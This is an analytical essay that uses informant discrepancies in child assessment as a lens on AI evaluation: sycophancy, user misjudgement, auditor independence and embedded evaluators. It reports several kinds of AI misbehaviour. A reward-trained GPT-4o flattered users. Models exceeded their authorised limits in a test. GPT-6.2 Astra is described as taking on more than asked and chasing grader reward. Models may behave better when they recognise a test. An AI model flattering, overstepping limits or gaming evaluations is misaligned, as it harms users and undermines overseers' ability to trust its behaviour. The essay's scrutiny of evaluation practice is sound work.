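Chen, Hwang-Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between parenting stress and informant discrepancies on symptoms of ADHD/ODD*, approached the problem by dividing parents' stress according to its source. They collected ratings of 299 Taiwanese children aged four to six, of whom psychiatrists had referred 69 as being at risk of ADHD and the rest came from eight kindergartens. Parents and teachers rated inattention, hyperactivity, defiance and internalising problems on matching items. The parents, 85 per cent of them mothers, also filled in a stress questionnaire with three parts:

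- parental distress, such as feeling incompetent, trapped or unsupported as a parent
- disappointment in dealings with the child
- stress from the child's difficult temperament

Parents gave higher scores than teachers did on all four kinds of symptom. The second and third kinds of stress were associated with both parents' and teachers' ratings, as one would expect if a difficult child is difficult with both. Parental distress was associated only with the parents' ratings, and it was the only kind of stress that predicted the discrepancies between the two sets of ratings.

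This is what distortion would look like, and the division of stress by source makes the study more informative than one that uses a single stress score. But the finding about discrepancies adds little to the finding about parents' ratings, because a difference score contains the parent's score. Chen and colleagues put both sets of ratings on a standard scale and subtracted the teacher's score from the parent's. The correlation of distress (X) with that difference (D) then follows from its correlations with the parent's score (P) and the teacher's (T):

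r(X, D) = (r(X, P) − r(X, T)) / √(2(1 − r(P, T)))

If distress correlated at .40 with parents' ratings and .05 with teachers', and the two sets of ratings correlated at .30 with each other, distress would correlate at about .30 with the difference between them.

The same parents also reported both their own distress and their child's symptoms, so a tendency to answer questionnaires negatively could explain part of the link. Nobody observed the children at home, where a distressed parent's child may be harder to manage. The results also don't explain why parents' scores were higher on average, because standardising the scores removes that difference before the analysis. A parent's distress gives a clinician good reason to look for other evidence about the child, but not to lower the parent's scores.

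### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Enjoyment, like distress, can affect how people rate what they see. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the clearest example, because enjoyment influenced both the model's training and the test the company used to check the model.

OpenAI says it trains a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined a new signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

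Giving users' predicted thumbs-up a modest weight in training can be enough to favour flattery. Suppose a user asks about an angry email she wants to send to her manager. In this invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer wins on the main signal alone. If the thumbs-up signal gets 30 per cent of the weight and the main signal gets the rest, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68.

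OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But the company had not told its expert testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI overruled the few testers who sensed that something was wrong, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well.

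That test was partly circular, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn a thumbs-up and then counted thumbs-up ratings among the evidence that the model was good. A high score is evidence that the training worked, but not that a thumbs-up was the right thing to train for.

Users complained publicly about the update that OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI attributes the withdrawal to two days of monitoring early usage and internal signals, "including user feedback", and doesn't mention the public complaints. Those complaints may well have influenced the decision, but how much is unknown.

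Users gave OpenAI conflicting feedback within a short time. Those in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but after the release, feedback from other users helped persuade the company to withdraw it. Both groups may have been accurate. A thumbs-up usually follows a single answer, whereas a complaint may describe a pattern that somebody noticed over a weekend, such as compliments that were pleasant at first but became alarming when repeated.

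Averages can also hide a minority. If 60 per cent of users like a new version slightly better, 35 per cent don't care and 5 per cent find it disturbing, the new version will win the A/B test. After a release to 100 million people, 5 million will find it disturbing, and posts from a tiny fraction of them are enough to make the update look like a disaster. OpenAI later said that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail.

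The company settled the matter by appealing to its Model Spec. No measurement could have settled it, because people who enjoyed the flattery were right that they enjoyed it, though they may have been wrong about whether it did them any good.

### What users can misjudge

Experiments support that suspicion. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering model or a more candid one. Those who talked to the flattering model became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated the flattering answers higher in quality, trusted the flattering model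 more and were more willing to use it again.

The researchers could not know who was right in each quarrel, and some people who refused to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. But they assigned people to the models at random, so the two groups should have been in the right about equally often. The difference in how sure people were that they were right must therefore have come from how the models responded, and participants did not rate the flattering model lower for it.

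Similarly, Anthropic found that in ordinary use, users rated conversations with Claude more favourably than others when the conversations might disempower them, by encouraging false beliefs, replacing their moral judgements or scripting their personal decisions. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations for this potential. Fewer than one in a thousand of the conversations were severe cases.

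When there were signs that users had actually acted on Claude's judgement in place of their own, their ratings fell below the usual level, and some expressed regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations well. A plausible reason is that people notice when an action goes wrong, such as sending a message that loses them a friend, but don't know when a belief they have accepted is false. The classifier used only what people wrote, and those who give ratings are not typical of all users, so the study is better evidence that this pattern exists than of how large it is.

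People can also misjudge something as concrete as whether AI saves them time. In a 2025 experiment, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had done so by 20 per cent. AI had actually increased their time by 19 per cent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

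That result is now dated, since it concerns 16 people using the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that programmers who had returned from the first experiment finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent faster, though both intervals included no effect. METR thought the true gain was likely to be larger, because many programmers disliked working without AI so much that they kept some tasks out of the experiment, probably the ones where it helped most. The programmers' belief that AI saves time is therefore much more plausible now. The first experiment is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong about the direction of an effect on their own work, even just after doing it.

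These studies are not a reason to distrust users in general. When Anthropic investigated complaints about Claude Code in 2026, it confirmed that quality had fallen. Users are probably better at noticing that a program has become forgetful than at judging whether its marriage advice was sound, because forgetfulness soon causes them problems. No study seems to have compared the two kinds of judgement directly.

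### The complaints about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company thought the model probably marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Within about ten days, some users were saying that Astra had become stupid.

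Some criticism in those days was about the model as it was at launch, not about a decline. In *Astra for Coding*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes letting the model run for 35 hours on an ambitious project, a version of the Python programming language with new features. It used around 4 billion tokens and, in his view, delivered nothing of value. He also called Astra "incredibly impressive" and said that he didn't yet know how to use it for software engineering. Someone counting negative posts might wrongly add his to the evidence that the model had got worse.

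OpenAI answered the complaints on September 12. According to the Chinese portal Sina, in 新浪网's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026), the product lead for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, said that his team had worked with some of the affected users and had found and fixed three faults:

- Some "skills", packaged instructions that people had written for earlier models, were activating too often or preventing Astra from checking its own work.
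- An optional experiment in managing the model's context could make it stop too early or reply to old messages. It affected roughly 4,000 to 5,000 users.
- Some engines had the wrong configuration, which measurably lowered the quality of the small part of the traffic that passed through them.

Users were therefore right in at least some cases that something was wrong. But the answer supports a smaller claim than the one in most complaints. The context experiment affected few people, and the faulty engines affected a small part of the traffic. Sina's summary gives no figure for the loss of quality, although OpenAI must have had one if the loss was measurable. The problem with the skills may not have been a decline, because instructions written for an older model could have suited Astra badly from the first day.

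Three days later, users were still complaining. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released a new version of its software and that some users said this helped but did not fix the problem. Based on forum posts, it said that Chinese-language users had been affected most and that the service had sent many of them to weaker models. It blamed a shortage of computing capacity. The forum posts are weak evidence, since people who suspect they were secretly switched to a weaker model are the most likely to post about it.

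The site also recommended a web page that claims to detect such a switch. The user gives the model three random challenges and pastes the answers into the page. Language models asked for random numbers tend to pick some numbers more often than others, and the pattern differs between models, so the page compares the answers with known patterns. The method is sensible in principle, and it could support the claim about weaker models if someone first tested it on many answers from known models and published its error rate. But a different system prompt might also change a model's pattern. Even a perfect detector would identify only which model had answered, so it would have missed all three faults that OpenAI described.

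No published measurement shows whether Astra as a whole got worse between its launch and mid-September. Opinion may have changed for other reasons. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations and opened it to paying subscribers over the following days, so the people who complained may not have been the ones who had praised it. Early users may also have moved on from impressive demonstrations to their own messier work. Running the same fifty tasks through the same subscription every day from the launch could have separated these explanations from a real decline.

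The dispute resembles the first step of the Attribution Bias Context Model. Users said that the AI model had become stupid, while OpenAI pointed to skills, an experiment and badly configured engines. In a family, this difference would suggest that the child was making excuses. But OpenAI, unlike its users, could inspect its servers, so its explanation by circumstances may have been better informed.

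In November, users and the company nearly agreed about how a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, behaved, but gave that behaviour different weight. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported that most of the feedback was negative. In his view, the model solved extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in his launch statement that the company still had work to do to make the models "nice to work with", but called their intelligence and capability extraordinary. A mathematician with a precisely stated problem might side with Altman, while someone with a vague request has more reason to side with Mowshowitz.

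### What developers expect, look for and stand to lose

Developers deserve the same scrutiny as parents and users, because their expectations affect what they notice. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance and put too little about it in the release notes. People who noticed a change in ChatGPT had no official description to compare it with.

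Developers test partly for problems they have seen before. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model" in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Its evidence included a new test, prompted by an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, that measured whether a model would go beyond the limits it had been given when its task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public product, did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. That is a large improvement on a serious problem, but Astra's true rate may be above zero. If the test had 100 independent cases, for example, zero failures would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent.

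Mowshowitz called GPT-6.2 Astra "pretty misaligned". He was writing about a later version and used the word in a different sense. He objected that the model took on more than people had asked for and pursued what an AI grader would reward. A model could do the wrong job even if it always stayed within its authorised limits. An evaluator would have to apply both definitions to the same version before treating the two verdicts as a conflict.

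Developers stand to lose sales and reputation if a launch disappoints. They can also lose users by denying a fault that people can see, so reporting good news isn't always in their interest. An admission of fault is more credible than a boast because it does the company some harm. But companies usually admit to faults after fixing them, when a short list of solved problems also reassures customers. OpenAI's list of three faults in Astra may be complete, or it may include only those the team had found in the first few days.

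The purpose of a report can also affect what a company remembers. Before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI treated the testers' doubts as subjective impressions and gave them less weight than good numbers. A week after the release, it wrote that these doubts had been "hinting at something important". The later view may be correct, but people who know the outcome tend to remember the warnings that came true. Notes the testers made at the time would show how strong their doubts were.

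A reporter's stake in the outcome does not prove that the report is wrong, just as a mother's depression does not prove that her report on her child is wrong. To find out whether developers judge their own models too leniently, researchers could take a set of conversations, hide which model and company produced them, and ask staff from several companies, users and outsiders to rate them. If a company's staff were more lenient than the other raters even with the labels hidden, their standards would differ. If they became lenient only when they knew the model was their own, that would be good evidence of bias. Outsiders who audit models for a living also have incentives, so their ratings would not be a neutral standard.

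After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some models early and comment directly. Comments can explain what is wrong, which a thumbs-down can't. But the volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts, who may be slow to notice the kind of flattery that pleased users in the A/B test.

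## How independent outside auditors are, and what they can see

In the preschool study, the coders who scored the children had no stake in the result. The mothers had not chosen or paid them and could not delete scores they disliked. The coders could also see how the child behaved with each adult. A third-party auditor of an AI model seems equally neutral, because the auditor did not build the model and does not sell it.

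However, an auditor can have independence, deep access or freedom to publish without having the others, so each needs separate evidence. An organisation that takes no money from an AI company may see only the public product, and one working in the company's office may need its permission to publish. The best evidence on independence comes from factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

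Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the plant and the state regulator. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

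*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator in 473 plants. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random, who received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors, judged against the colleges' readings, earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

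The researchers also sent the colleges to some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. At those plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just within the limit, presumably because a plant that looked too clean would attract attention. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

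Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest plants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts of the system as a package, so they cannot say which ones made it work. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor whose work was not checked could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors were not assigned at random. The experiment is strong evidence that the whole package worked in these plants, but not that a central pool of money alone would have been enough.

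### What carries over to AI audits

An auditor who can lose a client has a reason to be lenient, and professional rules may not prevent that leniency. AI evaluators can also lose access, since even an unpaid non-profit needs the company's permission to see unreleased models. It may also need that access to attract donors and staff. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. In Gujarat, by contrast, a plant could not dismiss its assigned auditor.

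The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI audits. Many auditors under Gujarat's old system hardly measured anything, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results. The regulator also had numerical limits for each pollutant, whereas AI companies and their critics often disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. Random assignment also needs many competent auditors. The Gujarat experiment had 34 to 42 firms, while Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as the company's evaluators and mentions early discussions with a few others.

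The experiment also does not measure the value of deeper access or of publication, because auditors under both systems visited plants in the same way and sent their reports to the same people. Plant operators knew the dates of the visits in advance and could run their plants more cleanly on the day. AI evaluators face a similar problem, because a model might behave better when it recognises a test.

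The repeat visits would be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of an AI audit's tests on the same version of the model. If the auditor had misreported three results, the chance of checking at least one of them would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, and the auditor would not know which. This would require the company to keep the old version and give the second evaluator the same access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made a related point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) when she said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. (Hugging Face is one of the organisations in discussions with Anthropic.)

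### Three disputes between developers and outsiders

When an outside auditor's result contradicts a developer's, the two may have tested different versions of the system, used different methods or judged the same evidence differently. In the dispute over OpenAI's o3 model, both the versions and the methods differed. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. In April 2025 Epoch tested the publicly released version and found that it solved about 10 per cent.

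Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, given the model more computing time or tested it on different problems, since the earlier set had 180 problems and the later one 290. For sets of that size, a 15-point gap is about four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation. The released model was also different, as OpenAI staff said they had optimised it for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's original results had also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, which attracted far less notice than the 25 per cent. A computer can check the answers, so OpenAI and Epoch had little room to judge them differently.

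Epoch was not fully independent of OpenAI, which had paid for the problems and could see most of the answers. Epoch had disclosed this only around the time of the o3 announcement, but it still published a score far below OpenAI's. Payment from a developer does not always lead to a flattering report, though we can't tell from one case how often it does. The scores are now out of date as a measure of ability. Models had reached 94 per cent by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

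In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of GPT-5 with 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 52 of the older GPT-4o's. OpenAI replied that the group had used the programming interface, which lacked some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and that the test did not reflect improvements made in early October, including an updated GPT-5. OpenAI was therefore disputing whether the test represented the current ChatGPT, and its reply did not show that the answers were harmless.

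*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), by Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends reaching a system the way its users do, with the same tools and filters. By that standard, the test was a poor guide to ChatGPT, but a better guide to applications that other companies build on GPT-5 without adding their own safeguards. To find out how much the safeguards helped, someone would have had to send the same 120 prompts through both routes on the same day. OpenAI could have done this most easily, since it could also have rerun the prompts on the August version.

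The evidence that the two models differ is weaker than the evidence that both often gave harmful answers. With 120 answers from each model, a difference of 11 could easily be chance (p is about .15 if the answers are treated as separate samples). Comparing the models prompt by prompt might be more sensitive, because both answered the same questions.

The clearest difference in judgement concerns a report Anthropic published in February 2026, which argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

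One survey question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50%", so sixteen such answers would fit a chance of 1 per cent or 49 per cent. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule out the danger. METR doubted that employees could judge this well in any case, partly because programmers in its own experiment had misjudged whether AI saved them time.

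Five of the 16 employees had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) criticised the company in its original review for counting the missing answer as a no, and dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Contacting people about their answers can pressure them to agree, as can happen when clinicians confront family members with one another's answers. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong here, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

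METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based its view on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR and the developer were assessing the same thing, but METR disagreed with the developer's reasoning. Comparing only their final risk ratings would have shown complete agreement and missed this disagreement, which was the most useful part of the review.

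### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models for the tests, so the results describe the models better than they describe the public products.

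Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own Claude Opus 4 in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying the system prompt when a user tried to override it, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some other attempts to get round their safeguards. In a test of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent and made few mistakes, while o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes. Which behaviour is better depends on the user. A lawyer checking a citation would probably prefer a refusal to an invented case, but someone trying to remember the name of a film may not mind a wrong guess.

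The two companies had an unusual relationship for auditors. Neither paid the other for a favourable result, and each would have gained from finding faults in its competitor's models. But each also knew that the other was about to publish findings about its models, which may have encouraged politeness. Anthropic's praise for a competitor's model is more credible than praise for its own would be, as is an admission of fault.

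The exercise could be turned into a test of whether developers favour their own models. Suppose that companies A and B both test both companies' models, scored from 0 to 100:

| | A's models | B's models | Lead of A's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's test | 90 | 80 | +10 |
| B's test | 82 | 88 | −6 |

In this invented example, A's models lead B's by 10 points on A's test and trail by 6 on B's, for an average lead of 2. Each company's models do 8 points better against the competitor's on its own test than on average, and this difference is the home advantage. It may reflect bias, but it may also arise because each company trained its models to do well on its own test or knows better how to prompt them. Anthropic warned in 2025 that small differences in access and its familiarity with its own models made a fair comparison difficult. The companies also used different tests, so their published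 results can't be used to fill in such a table.

### What evaluators can see from inside a company

Until recently, outside evaluators usually worked on an almost finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving them early versions, versions with fewer safeguards and, for some organisations, the models' written reasoning. Evaluators therefore saw more than a customer does, but they missed much of what happens before a release. Apollo Research, which looks for covert misbehaviour by AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody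 can discover that by questioning the model.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR's staff "employee-like" access. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues.

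A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

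| Evaluator and company | Agreed access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Staff, offices and internal tools | Redactions in categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
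| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and old transcripts | Redactions; no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The agreed terms support this argument. But OpenAI has called the work a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so the pledge may yet be kept.

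Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will see trade secrets, but it also gives OpenAI some say over who audits it. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors and promised that payment would never depend on the results. An assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the company, a problem that random assignment addressed in Gujarat.

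Goodfire, by contrast, will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. It may well make the models safer, but Goodfire is a poor substitute for a neutral observer because its findings are mainly for OpenAI.

Inside access does not guarantee influence either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. The Gujarat plants cut pollution because the regulator could fine or close them, whereas an AI company that invites an evaluator can receive a damning report and change nothing.

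### What evaluators can publish

Under contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, assessors needed the company's written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI said it checked the work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The terms of the agreement also counted as confidential, which could have prevented assessors from explaining how the company had restricted them.

If a company has the right to approve audit reports before publication, the published reports can mislead readers even if it seldom blocks one. Suppose that four of ten audits find a serious problem and the company blocks two of those four. The public sees eight reports, two of them unfavourable, and concludes that a quarter of audits find serious problems, when the true figure is 40 per cent. If the auditors could at least announce that the company had blocked a report, readers would know that the published reports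 were incomplete.

Anthropic still had a general veto over METR's review of its February report, but it did not use it and made no redactions. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic gave up the veto but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what the company removed.

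OpenAI can ask its embedded evaluators to redact material or delay publication, but it cannot ask Apollo Research to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as essential. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

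These rights let readers see that information is missing, but don't supply it. Transluce's public report cannot include results about internal models, which are the results most likely to reveal a problem before release. Delay can also make a finding less useful, because a report held back for three months could describe a version customers no longer use. A short delay may still be sensible if publishing at once would help someone exploit a fault.

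The effect of redaction has varied a great deal. In a review of another Anthropic report in March 2026, METR (2026) found that five redactions had only slightly reduced the public's understanding of the risk. The public lost much more through the redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely give its main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October.

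Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, particularly if faster development is dangerous. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Readers therefore cannot check the step that required the most judgement. They do know roughly what is missing, because METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

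When the public cannot see the evidence, it has to rely more on the auditor's independence. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if the METR staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors, METR itself would probably have to withdraw over conflicts of interest. METR's criticism of the 16-person survey shows that such ties don't prevent it from finding fault with Anthropic in public, but they could still affect how it interprets ambiguous evidence. One remedy would be to give a second group without those ties the same unredacted evidence and have it write down its conclusions before reading METR's.

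## Combining reports that disagree

Psychologists often have to combine several reports on a child into one score or verdict, for example to decide who can enter a treatment trial. They can reach opposite verdicts from the same reports by combining them differently. *Research Review* (2017), an article on combining informants' reports in diagnosis, concluded that researchers and clinicians had few solid recommendations to follow. It called for testing the methods against outside criteria, such as how children later fare and respond to treatment.

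### The common methods

Suppose that Robby's teacher scores him 76 for aggression and his parents score him 54, where any score above 65 is a reason for concern. He counts as having a problem if one score above 65 is enough, but not if both must be above 65. If the scores are averaged, he just misses the cut-off, because his average is exactly 65.

| Method | Formula for reports x₁ to xₙ | When it is appropriate |
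|---|---|---|
| Average | (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n | Informants measure the same thing about equally well and make independent errors |
| Highest rating | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Informants overlook problems but seldom exaggerate them |
| "Any informant" | Positive if at least one x is above the cut-off | One informant's concern is enough |
| "All informants" | Positive if every x is above the cut-off | Only a problem that everyone sees should count |
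| Separate scores | x₁, …, xₙ, each with its own weight in a prediction | Informants may contribute different information |
| Latent variable | xᵢ = λᵢη + uᵢ, solved for η | Informants agree only because of the trait η |

Averaging reduces random error. If each report has error variance σ² and the errors are independent, the average of n reports has error variance σ²/n. A psychologist who knows one informant is less accurate can give that report less weight. But an average keeps any error that all the informants share, and it hides where the problem occurs. For example, a boy who scores 65 both at home and at school has the same average as Robby.

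A clinic that uses the highest score is applying the "any informant" rule, because the highest score is above the cut-off whenever at least one report is. The highest score also tends to rise with the number of forms, so a child can look worse simply because a third person returned the questionnaire. If informants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at the usual .28, the highest of two scores is on average 4.8 points above the mean, and the highest of three is 7.2 points above.

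Using one cut-off for every method makes some methods stricter than others. If scores follow a bell curve and two informants' scores correlate at .28, about 7 per cent of children score above 65 on any one form. The higher of the two scores is above 65 for about 12 per cent of children, but the average is above 65 for only 3 per cent, because a very high score from one informant usually comes with a more ordinary score from the other. A fair comparison would give each method its own cut-off, chosen to produce the same rate of false alarms.

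Lapalme, Bégin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Discriminant Validity Indices of Parent, Teacher, and Multi-Informant Reports*, studied 370 Quebec children aged six to nine who had been referred to special school services and 183 who had never been referred. Parents' scores, teachers' scores and the average of the two all missed many of the referred children. Using the higher of the two scores identified more of them without reducing specificity, the share of unreferred children whom a method correctly does not flag.

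At the same cut-off, using the highest score produces at least as many false alarms as using either report alone. It produced hardly any more here, probably because few of the unreferred children scored high on either form. An ordinary school has many children with moderate difficulties and no referral, and the rule might flag a lot of them. Using referral as the criterion also somewhat favours this method. If either a worried parent or teacher can start a referral, the "any informant" rule resembles the process that produced the two groups.

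### Three informants and a rare problem

An invented example illustrates the choice between "any" and "all". Suppose that a parent, a teacher and a grandparent each notice a problem in 60 per cent of the children who have it (their sensitivity) and wrongly report it in 10 per cent of those who don't (their false alarm rate). Suppose also that their errors are independent.

Under the "any" rule, the clinic misses a child with the problem only if all three informants miss it. The probability of that is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, so the clinic finds 93.6 per cent of children with the problem. It avoids a false alarm only if all three informants correctly report no problem, so the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent. Under the "all" rule, the clinic finds 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, of children with the problem, and the false alarm rate is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent.

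If 5 per cent of children have the problem, then among 1,000 children 50 have it and 950 do not:

| Rule | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Flagged, with the problem | Flagged, without it | Flagged children who have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One informant alone | 60% | 10% | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Any of three | 93.6% | 27.1% | 47 | 257 | 15% |
| At least two of three | 64.8% | 2.8% | 32 | 27 | 55% |
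| All three | 21.6% | 0.1% | 11 | 1 | 92% |

Under the "any" rule, the clinic finds nearly every child who has the problem, but about five in six of the children it flags are healthy. Under the "all" rule, almost every child it flags has the problem, but it misses 39 of the 50 who do. Requiring two informants finds slightly more of these children than relying on one, and produces less than a third as many false alarms.

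These informants are useful even though their yes-or-no verdicts would correlate at only about .11. The correlation is low because the problem is rare and most positive reports are false alarms.

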